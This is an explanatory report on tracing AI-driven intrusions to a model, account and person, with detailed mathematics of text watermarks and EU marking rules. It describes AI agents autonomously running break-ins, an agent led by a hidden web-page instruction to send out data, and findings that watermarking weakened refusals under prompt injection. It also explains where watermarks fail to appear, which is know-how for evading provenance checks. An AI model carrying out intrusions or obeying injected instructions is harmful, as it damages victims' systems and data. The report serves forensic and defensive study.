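# Tracing AI-generated attack code: what watermarks, signatures and logs can show about an intrusion

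## What has to be established after an AI-driven intrusion

An AI-driven intrusion is a break-in to a computer system in which an AI model chooses and carries out some or all of the steps. As with any intrusion, investigators have to work out who or what was behind it, which is called attribution. But now there is a model between the damaged system and the person who started the attack, often one that a company runs on its own computers and rents out to customers. Investigators have to trace the code and requests to a model, the model to a customer's account, and the account to a person or an organisation.

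*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database of published reports, listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected, 177 of them in 2026. The count includes frauds with cloned voices as well as break-ins. The AI only assisted a human in 197 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25. The database lists a model for only 119 of the attacks.

### How an agent breaks into a system

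A language model takes in text and produces text. To act on another computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions and carries out its commands. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or a program that sends web requests. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with such tools. The provider is the company that runs the model and serves it to customers' accounts, and the operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work.

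Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, built a small agent of this kind that runs in a loop to attack practice websites. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one tool call, such as an instruction to fetch a page. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, which may be a page's source or a command's output. The model then uses that result to write its next call. The loop stops when the model calls a tool named "finish" or after twenty turns.

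Bigger systems repeat this loop for longer and use more than one model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that Google's analysts believe carried out the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage. The system links several agents, some using leading commercial models and others using models the attackers host themselves, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

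Only the last part of each model turn, the attack payload, reaches the target. The payload is code or a request that an attacker sends to break into a system or act inside it. The model's instructions and most of its reasoning stay on the attacker's side. Afterwards, the target's owner finds log entries, some commands with their times, and perhaps a few files.

An AI-driven intrusion can leave a lot of material to examine. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked such campaigns for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, the attackers first planted a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server, and then handed over to an AI agent. One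 agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. Another campaign passed 8,000 commands in twelve days. Some of the scripts still contained section headers and notes of the model's reasoning.

### Five questions

The victim wants to know who did it, but "who" might mean a machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible. Herbert Lin's 2016 paper *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* gives the example of an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, who is in Greece, has taken over her machine. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose head recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer who complained about the San Francisco site. An investigator who has traced the attack to Karen's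 computer has identified only a machine. Clark and Landau had made much the same point in an earlier essay, which argued that the attribution problem is really several problems.

An agent adds problems of its own. After an AI-driven intrusion there are five things to establish:

1. Did an AI model generate the material?
2. Which model generated it?
3. In which session, and under which account? (A session is one connected run of model calls, which the provider records under an account.)
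4. What did the agent do?
5. Who is responsible?

Answering one question on the list does not lead the investigator to the next answer.

A firm with good reason to think a model wrote the code on its server has barely narrowed the list of suspects. ITPro quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as assuming that all attackers now use AI in some capacity. Evidence that a model was used also does not identify which one. In the intrusion described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had logged more than 17,000 events and knew that an agent was behind them, but did not know which model the agent ran on. Even the finding that AI was used may be uncertain. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 110 of its 289 cases as "strong" rather than "confirmed", which means that a credible investigator inferred the use of AI from evidence such as the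 style of the code or its comments, without observing it directly.

Even if investigators identify the model, a popular one serves many customers at once, and any of them could have produced the script. The attacker may also have used more than one model. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies, so each company held only part of the evidence. If the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public and anyone can run it without a provider, there may be no account to find.

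An account, in turn, does not show what happened at the target. A session log contains the commands that a model wrote, but a command can fail or never run. In a May 2026 case in the AI Incident Database, researchers linked many malicious packages on RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, to OpenAI agents. OpenAI confirmed use of the platform but had not verified the malicious uploads. RubyGems, which had removed over 500 packages, could not confirm that an AI had written them. Together, the two statements did not establish that OpenAI's agents had uploaded the packages.

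Responsibility is even harder to establish. Google's analysts had the attackers' code, which contained comments in Russian, but named neither a group nor a state. That was sensible, because the language of a comment is weak evidence of who gave the orders. Attackers' habits may also be becoming weaker evidence. Security firms have long told hacking groups apart by their characteristic tools and techniques, but *Synthetic APTs* (2026) points out that an AI agent draws on the same toolset whichever group it has been set up to imitate, so its habits may identify only the toolset.

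The operator of the agent may also have meant no harm. Chocron and colleagues separate intentional harm, where a malicious operator uses an agent to cause damage, from unintentional harm, where the operator had a legitimate purpose. An agent browsing the web for an honest customer can read a hidden instruction on a page and start sending out data. Tracing the activity would then lead to the right account, but the account holder would not be the attacker.

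Work on other kinds of case reaches the same view. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) asks, for states, whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It says that a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. Its example is Stuxnet, the sabotage program discovered in 2010. The paper rates the technical evidence of Stuxnet's origin as strong, yet no public record identifies the unit or commander who authorised it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) holds that, for groups of agents that work together, what occurred, what caused it and who is answerable each need their own standard of evidence.

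### Who holds the evidence

The victim, the provider and the operator each hold only part of the evidence, which makes the five questions harder to answer.

The victim can see the requests that arrived, the addresses they came from, the commands that ran and the files left on the disk. None of this includes the name of an account with an AI company, and even with a complete log the victim may not know which company to contact.

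The provider has the opposite view of an intrusion. In the set-up that Chocron and colleagues assume, it records the input, output, time, session and account for each model call, but does not see the harness, the tools or their effects on the outside world. It may see a description of those effects, since the harness feeds results back to the model as text, but the operator controls the harness and can change that text before sending it. Providers do catch abuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. But finding an abusive account is a different task from finding the account behind a particular break-in. Chocron and colleagues call the split between the two views the observability gap and propose a protocol for closing it.

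The operator controls the harness and so could have the fullest record of the instructions, tools, calls and results, in order. Investigators seldom see this record, and when they do, it is often partly by luck. IT Brew reported that Unit 42 could read one attacker's configuration files and model chat logs because the agent had accidentally started a file server in its own home directory. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco's security group Talos collected from attackers' machines. Such material is valuable but needs care because, as Sardianos and colleagues put it, the record is "produced by the suspects".

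Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of an intrusion from public traces. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours doing this for OpenAI agents that had reportedly targeted the Australian government and other organisations. They found that the agents had gained access to staging environments, the test copies of websites. But some of the agents' tactics had erased records or put them out of reach, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data.

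### Marks, habits and records

The traces themselves differ in how they came to exist, and this affects how far anyone should trust them.

Some evidence comes from marks that somebody placed on purpose. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, which a detector with the right key can find. Some watermarks also carry a watermark message, a few bits that might encode a model number. A signed label is a visible statement of origin with a cryptographic signature, attached to a file or a request. A canary is distinctive content that a defender plants so that it can later turn up in someone else's records, such as a provider's logs. Investigators can find these marks only if somebody set them up before the agent wrote its script or read the page containing the canary.

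Other traces are fingerprints, which are recognisable patterns that a model or harness produces without anyone having intended them. The section headers in Unit 42's scripts may be one. Fingerprints require no preparation or help from the provider, but they may not be unique to one model, and they may disappear in the next version.

An audit log is a time-ordered record of what an agent was told, what it produced and what it did. A provider's session log and a victim's server log each cover part of this. Logs can connect a text to an account or a command to its result, which the text alone cannot do. How much a log proves depends on who kept it, what they left out and whether they could have altered it.

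### Two error rates

A test for a watermark or fingerprint will sometimes be wrong, either by missing the property it is meant to detect or by flagging a case that lacks it. The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of cases without the property that it flags.

A hypothetical test for machine-written code is run on 1,000 scripts, of which models wrote 200 and people wrote 800. It flags 180 of the machine-written scripts, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 8 of the human-written ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 188 scripts it flags, 180, or about 96%, are machine-written.

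If the same test is run on another 1,000 scripts, of which models wrote only 10, then at the same rates it flags 9 of the 10 and about 10 of the 990 that people wrote. About half of its flags are now wrong. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that a flagged script is 99% certain to be machine-written, because that probability also depends on how common machine-written scripts are among those tested. The problem is worse for a provider that searches many thousands of sessions for a single one.

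### An invented case

Suppose a firm discovers a break-in on its web server. Its staff recover a script of 1,200 tokens and, from the server's log, 400 short web requests with their timestamps. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word, a piece of a word or a symbol.) The staff suspect that an AI agent carried out the attack, but they don't know whose agent it was.

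The script is the longest connected piece of writing investigators have, so it is the best place to look for signs that a model wrote it, and perhaps of which model. A watermark is a slight bias across many word choices, so detecting one takes a long sample, and code requires a longer sample than prose because it leaves the writer fewer free choices. The comments and layout may also contain a model's fingerprints. The script gives some idea of what the agent was trying to do, but finding it on a disk doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

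The requests are poorly suited to carrying a watermark because each is short, and web protocols and the addresses on the firm's site determine much of its wording. 400 requests together might show a pattern characteristic of the harness. They are most useful for establishing which pages the agent tried and in what order, what it changed after a failure and, if the log includes the server's replies, which attempts worked.

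A fast, sustained pace in the timestamps suggests that software was sending the requests, but pace alone is weak evidence of an AI model because simple scanning programs sent rapid requests long before AI agents existed. The timestamps are more useful for finding the session. If the firm can persuade a provider to look, they narrow the search from everything the provider has stored to the sessions that were active in a few known minutes.

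None of the three items identifies the person responsible. To identify them, the firm would need the name behind an account and some evidence of what that person had asked the agent to do. The firm does not yet know whether there is an account, and there is none if the operator ran an open-weight model on their own machine.

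## How a statistical watermark is written into text and detected

Any watermark in the firm's 1,200-token script would be in the tokens themselves, which the provider's software would have chosen slightly differently than usual.

### Picking the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token k is exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over every token i in the vocabulary, where l_k is the logit of token k. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

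Suppose the model that wrote the script had written "try the next" in a comment, and gave "page" a 50% probability of being the next word and "path" and "link" 25% each. Any of the three would fit. An ordinary system picks one using a random number that it then discards, while a watermarking system uses a number that someone can recompute later.

The software produces such numbers with a hash function, which turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The input is a secret key together with the last few tokens of the text. Anyone who has the key can recompute the numbers for each token in the finished text, while the token choices look random to everyone else.

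### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used such numbers to favour some tokens over others. At each position, the software takes four steps:

1. It hashes the preceding token, along with the key if there is one, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. With that generator, it splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
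3. It adds a fixed bias δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and draws the next token as usual.

The split changes with the preceding token, so "path" may be green after "next" and red after "the".

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "path" and "link" each had a probability of 50% and only "path" was green, its probability would rise to 88%. But if a red token had a probability of 99% and a green one had 1%, the red token would still have a probability of 93%. The bias therefore has the most effect where no token was already much more likely than the others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that never uses a red token. Its watermark is easier to detect, but the rule would sometimes forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

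To look for the watermark, a detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the tokens are on it. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. The test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens tested, g is the number of them that are green, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a chance departure from that figure. So z measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give. In theory, unmarked text exceeds z = 4 about three times in 100,000.

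Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this method on a small open-weight model that continued passages of news-like web text, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The 200-token continuations contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of the continuations scored above z = 4. The detector flagged none of the roughly 500 human-written passages, but that sample is far too small to confirm a false-positive rate of three in 100,000.

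### Changing only the source of randomness

Because δ alters the model's probabilities, a large δ can make the text worse. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, proposed a method that doesn't change the probabilities. As he explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the software still picks each token as often as the model's probabilities require, but it uses a keyed function instead of a random draw.

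Aaronson gave the exact rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token i, the model supplies a probability p_i and the keyed function supplies a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

If "path" has a probability of 0.8 and "link" 0.2, the keyed function might give them the numbers 0.6 and 0.9. The software raises each number to the power of 1/probability and writes the token with the highest result. The result is 0.6^1.25, or about 0.53, for "path" and 0.9^5, or about 0.59, for "link", so the software writes "link". It chooses an unlikely token only when that token's number is close to 1. Over many such draws, it still chooses "path" 80% of the time, so a reader without the key notices nothing.

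Without the prompt, the detector cannot recover the probabilities, but it can recompute r for every token in the text and add up ln(1/(1−r)). Each token contributes 1 on average in unmarked text and more in watermarked text, because the rule tends to select tokens with large values of r. A choice between two equally likely tokens contributes 1.5 on average, so 200 such choices would total about 300, compared with about 200 for unmarked text of the same length, with a standard deviation of 14.

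An OpenAI engineer built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough to give a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it, but Aaronson said in an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, that Google DeepMind had deployed something "extremely similar" in Gemini.

Google's watermarking method is SynthID-Text, and Anthropic now uses a version of it for Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes how it replaces the single random draw that normally picks each token with a knockout tournament. The software hashes the key and the last four tokens to get a seed, which a separate function for each round uses to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value for that round advances,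 and ties are broken at random.

A three-round tournament needs eight candidates, and the same token can appear among them several times. Suppose the eight draws after "try the next" produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Times drawn | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 | Value in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| page | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| path | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| link | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In round 1, the first pair is two copies of "page", so "page" goes through. "Page" then loses to "path" in the second pair and to "link" in the third. The fourth pair, "path" against "link", is a tie, and a coin flip picks "path". That leaves one "page", one "link" and two copies of "path". In round 2, "page" and "link" tie and a coin flip picks "link". The other pair is two copies of "path", so "path" goes through. In the final, "path" has a 1 and "link" has a 0, so the software writes "path".

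The values for "path" are 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. A detector with the key recomputes these values for every token and averages them over the whole text. Unmarked text averages near 0.5 and watermarked text somewhat higher. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which put more evidence into each token, although the later rounds add less than the early ones.

Across many random seeds, each of the eight candidates is equally likely to win, so on average the tournament produces each token as often as the model would without it. In a live trial, Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

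### Why exact output leaves little room

All three methods depend on the model having a choice between tokens, and entropy measures how much choice there is. For tokens with probabilities p_i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. Two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits.

If only one token is possible, the entropy is zero and no method can leave a trace. With a green list of half the vocabulary, the forced token is as likely to be red as green. Aaronson's rule picks the only candidate whatever number it is assigned, and all eight entrants in the tournament are the same token. Even if a token's probability is 99%, there is a 92% chance that all eight entrants will be that token.

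Aaronson's example of text that is hard to watermark was a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where the model might have some freedom in the spacing but none in the numbers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a line of code, a standard loop that adds up the entries of an array. A programmer and a model would finish the line in much the same way once it has begun, and a different token might break the code. In their experiments, the watermark also failed on a passage of hockey results (z = 2.4), where a fixed date format left few choices, and on a near-copy of an existing article (z = −1.1).

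Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate the effect of entropy using their own measure, spike entropy, S = Σ p_i/(1 + c·p_i), where the constant c depends on γ and δ. When γ is 0.5 and δ is the natural logarithm of 2, c is 1/3, and a watermarked text of T tokens with average spike entropy S should contain at least (2/3)·T·S green tokens on average. For a forced token, S is 0.75 and the formula gives a green share of one half, the same as chance. When the model spreads its probability evenly over a large vocabulary, S is close to 1 and the green share is close to two-thirds.

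Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect a keyed-draw watermark grows in proportion to log(1/α)/H², where H is the average entropy per token and α is the error rate the investigator will accept. Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the required length, but halving the entropy quadruples it.

A watermark is usually harder to detect in code than in ordinary language, because most code has lower entropy (Lin, Xin and colleagues, *CODE ACROSTIC*, 2025). If a script had a quarter of the entropy per token of an essay, a detector would need sixteen times as many tokens for the same confidence. Comments are more promising, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) points out, because their wording does not affect what the code does. Detection may get harder as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger or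 more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can lower entropy further.

### Testing the script and a single request

Suppose the provider of the model that wrote the firm's script used green lists with γ = 0.5. Syntax and earlier choices determined most of the 1,200 tokens, but the model chose 200 freely, and 130 of those are green. Unmarked text would average 100 green tokens out of 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The z-score is therefore 30/7.1, or about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach only about once in 100,000 times.

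This assumes that the detector can identify the 200 free tokens. The basic test can't, so it counts all 1,200. If the 1,000 forced tokens split evenly, 630 of the 1,200 are green, 30 more than chance would give. The forced tokens raise the standard deviation to 17.3, so z falls to about 1.7. Unmarked text would score at least that high about once in 24 tries. Detectors for some code watermarks therefore score only the places where the writer probably had a choice.

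A single web request provides far less evidence. If 13 of its 20 free tokens are green, the share is 65%, the same as in the script, but z is only 3/2.2, or about 1.3. At that share, z equals 0.3 × √T, where T is the number of free tokens, so a detector would need about 178 free tokens for z to reach 4.

Even a z of 1.3 makes the request look more suspicious than it is. The usual conversion from z to a probability relies on the bell curve, which gives a 9% chance that unmarked text would score this high. An exact calculation, which treats each token as a coin toss, gives 13%, so about 50 of 400 unrelated, unmarked requests of this length would score as high by chance. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar error in short texts, where holding false positives to one in a thousand required a threshold close to 4 rather than the 3.09 given by the bell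 curve. For the 200 tokens in the script, the exact calculation gives about one in 75,000, so the correction hardly matters there.

### Can the firm pool the 400 requests?

If each request has 20 free tokens, the whole set has 8,000. With 65% of them green, z would be about 26.8. That score would usually overstate the evidence, because the formula treats every token as a separate coin toss, and tokens in a server log are rarely that independent. An agent probing one website will send the same folder names and form fields repeatedly. The hash gives the same result for the same input, so a token that follows the same context always gets the same colour, and counting it 400 times adds no new evidence.

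In the extreme case, all 400 requests are identical. An unmarked request has a one in eight chance of containing at least 13 green tokens out of 20. If it contains 13 by chance, 400 copies of it give a z of 26.8.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reports errors of this kind in real text. The researchers tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each with ten different keys, for a total of a million tests on text that contained no watermark. The standard test raised many more false alarms than theory predicted. One passage consisted largely of repeated line breaks and list markers, and the green-list test put the probability of its score arising by chance at 10⁻²¹.

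The remedy was to score each combination of context and token only once and to use an exact calculation instead of the bell curve. With both changes, the false-positive rates matched the theory almost perfectly whenever the hash used at least one earlier token. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) later gave a mathematical basis for discarding repeats, showing that the best detection rule they could derive for Aaronson's method does the same. They add that repetition tends to be more common when a model writes code or completes lists, so the firm has particular reason to worry about it.

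The firm can pool its requests, but each distinct combination of context and token counts only once. If the 8,000 tokens contain 300 different combinations and 195 are green, z is about 5.2 and pooling has worked. If they contain only 40 combinations and 26 are green, z is about 1.9. The firm must also choose which requests to include before it sees their scores, because picking the greenest ones would produce a high score from unmarked text.

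Even distinct requests may not be usable in full. SynthID-Text computes the seed for each token from the four tokens before it. At the start of a request, those earlier tokens are in model output that never reached the server, so the detector cannot score the request's first four tokens properly. If the model wrote a short program that then generated the requests, any watermark would be in the program. The requests might show no trace of it, because the model did not choose their wording token by token.

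### Why the test needs a key

The firm cannot do this arithmetic on its own, because it needs the key to tell which tokens are green and to recompute the numbers that Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text use. It also needs the right tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because dividing the text differently changes the inputs to the hash. *ByteMark* (2026) points out that the tokenizers of closed models may not be public either.

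If the firm does not know which model to suspect, it has to get the script tested under each provider's key, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten providers each ran a test with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one would flag an unmarked script would be about one in 10,000.

A provider uses the same key to write and detect the watermark. It could publish that key so that anyone could test for the watermark, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe both a public and a secret-key version of their method. But Aaronson told AXRP that a public key would make it easier to pass off other text as the model's, or to alter marked text until the detector no longer flagged it.

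A drawback of secrecy is that everyone else has to trust the provider. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of police who ask OpenAI whether its model wrote a letter connected with a terrorist attack. If OpenAI says no, the police cannot tell whether it ran the test. Aaronson replied that he hoped for a watermark with two keys, a private one to write it and a public one to check it, but in 2023 he did not know how to build one.

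*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposes hiding a digital signature in the generated text. The provider creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. To embed it, the software draws possible wordings and rejects those that do not fit the signature. Error correction adds spare information, which helps a detector fill gaps where the model had little choice of wording.

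Other designs make the public detector different from the system that writes the watermark. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that is meant to be open to study without making it easy to work out how to produce the watermark. The design relies on neural networks, so it lacks the mathematical guarantees of a digital signature. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) sets a stricter standard for its public-key versions, which must stay secure even when an attacker has the verification key.

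With a design like these, the firm could test its script against every provider's public key without sending the script to anyone or relying on a provider's answer. The main obstacle is that the script would be too short to hold a digital signature. A signature usually takes several hundred bits, and 200 free choices between two equally likely tokens hold only 200. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes text's limited capacity as a bottleneck for signature-based schemes. It also reports a later result by Fairoze and others that a public watermark resistant to both forgery and editing can exist in principle, but is impractical unless embedding methods become more robust.

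## Which models mark their output, and who can test for the mark

Without its own key, the firm needs a provider that watermarks its models' text and will test a sample for outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that text from its new Claude models would carry a watermark, a change it made to comply with new EU transparency rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

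### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if their systems' output is used in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

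An investigator should compare these dates with the date of the break-in. If the attack on the firm happened in October and the agent ran on a system launched in the spring, the provider had no duty at that time to mark anything.

Even now, the duty may not cover the kind of material the firm has. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude source code from the scope of Article 50, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). The Commission's own explanation of the guidelines also lists source code as excluded, along with short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, and output that passes between machines without any person seeing it.

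The law probably did not require a mark on the firm's script or its 400 requests, because the script is source code and the requests went from one machine to another. It is less clear whether the comments in the script needed a mark. William Fry thinks the exclusion likely extends to comments inside code but not to separate documentation, and warns that the boundary is uncertain. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

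A provider can still mark code voluntarily. If it adds the watermark at the model level, the mark will appear in code as well as other output, wherever the code leaves the model a choice.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, contains most of the practical detail. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to prove that their own methods are adequate. Signatories commit to putting an imperceptible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens. Shorter text is exempt because the drafters considered the available techniques too unreliable to require. Files that can hold metadata also get a signed label.

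The code makes logging output optional and explicitly creates no general commitment to keep prompts or user interactions. A provider can therefore meet all its marking commitments without keeping the session records that would link output to an account.

### What Anthropic marks

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with a text watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark should be present whether the operator used the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code or their own harness connected to Anthropic's API. It also applies to models used through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

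Text from some older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer has changed certain default settings. Text that a model wrote before Anthropic added marking to that model has no watermark. The list gives no starting dates for the older models, so an investigator with a script written in September would have to ask Anthropic whether marking had begun by then.

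Anthropic states that code generally carries less of the watermark than prose does. It gives no detection rate for code, which is the figure a firm investigating an intrusion would most want.

The watermark also contains nothing about the user, and Anthropic says that neither it nor its key would let anyone identify a person, an organisation or a conversation. The key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote at least part of the text. A positive result would therefore point the firm to Anthropic's models, but would not show which of the 19 was involved or who was using it.

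Few people can run the test because the detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses also have access, but only to check their own Claude output to meet their own legal duties. Companies that have been broken into are not on the list. The title of Stellman (2026), *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, was still accurate for most readers in late November.

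The code of practice permits this restriction. It generally requires a detector to be open to the public if the public may come across the content. But the drafters accepted that watermark tests on plain text can give misleading or low-confidence results, so signatories may limit those tests to verified experts until better methods exist. This is in tension with the guidelines, which, in William Fry's summary, favour publicly available detectors that people can ideally run on their own machines. If the watermark relies on a secret key, such a detector would make the key public.

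### Google, OpenAI and open-weight models

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). The company's July announcement, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), names SynthID, Google's family of watermarks for text and other media, as one of its tools. The announcement does not list the Gemini models or products whose text carries the mark, so an investigator cannot look up the coverage as they can for Claude.

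It is less clear whether OpenAI watermarks text. Massin lists OpenAI, Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as companies working with Google on watermarking tools that use SynthID. But Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) describes OpenAI as using SynthID to mark images. OpenAI's own text watermark, which Aaronson worked on, never got past the prototype stage.

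OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the part of the code that applies to providers. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed it, according to the European Commission (2026). Signing commits a company to watermark longer passages of text, but it is not evidence that a particular model was watermarking its output on the day of an attack. The investigator has to ask each company which of its models watermark text, since when, and whether the watermark extends to code and tool calls.

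DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, have not signed the code. They may still mark their text, since a company can comply with the Act without signing.

Article 50 does not require the developer of an open-weight model to mark its output, because the article applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, and not to the general-purpose models inside them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines only encourage developers of general-purpose models to build in marking. A company that offers the public a chatbot based on an open-weight model must still mark the chatbot's output.

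All the methods described so far work in the software that draws each token, which is separate from the model's published parameters. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machine also chooses that software. Unless it adds a watermark, the output contains none to detect, and no provider holds a key.

### Does a watermark change what an agent does?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind report that their watermarks do not reduce the quality of the text. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, though it gives no sample sizes or scores. Google's evidence is stronger. Users' ratings hardly changed in the live trial on about 20 million Gemini responses, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side in a controlled study saw no difference in quality.

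Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026, examines whether watermarking changes a model's behaviour. Lasso, which sells security products for AI systems, applied SynthID-Text to six models using the non-distortionary setting, which is designed to leave a model's probabilities unchanged on average. It compared runs with and without the watermark, testing whether models refused harmful requests and whether agents called the right tool with the right inputs. The refusal tests included prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the material the model reads.

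Lasso found that the watermark affected whether tool calls were correct and weakened refusals under prompt injection. The size of the effect depended on the model and the key.

Lasso reports two measures, because an overall score can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks both with and without a watermark. If the watermark makes it fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, its score stays the same but its behaviour has changed on 20 tasks. Lasso calls this kind of change sampling drift.

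Even an unmarked model can answer the same request differently the second time, so Lasso compared the watermark's effect with that of changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. On some models, the watermark changed more outcomes than the temperature change did.

These results are consistent with Google's. Google measured whether people liked the answers to a wide variety of questions, and a reader can like two differently worded answers equally well. But in a tool call, one different token can send an agent to another file or address.

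SynthID-Text's design also suggests why the key would matter. The method preserves the model's probabilities when averaged over many random seeds, but a provider with one key gets the same seed whenever the same four tokens come before the token being chosen. This is likely at the start of a reply, because the same few tokens may precede it in thousands of conversations. If a model normally begins with a refusal 70% of the time, the average over many keys would still be 70%, but one key might raise the refusal rate to 90% and another might lower it to 40%.

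Lasso's findings are a good reason to test agents with the watermark switched on, but they are weaker evidence about Claude. Every points out that Anthropic has not published its exact production settings, so Lasso could not have reproduced them. Lasso also has a commercial interest in showing that agents carry risks. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing the same paired comparison for its own models, with separate figures for tool calls and refusals.

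If watermarks do disturb tool calls, providers will have a reason to leave those calls unmarked, and the exclusion for machine-to-machine output may allow it. Investigators would then find no watermark in the attack payloads those calls contain.

### Getting the script tested

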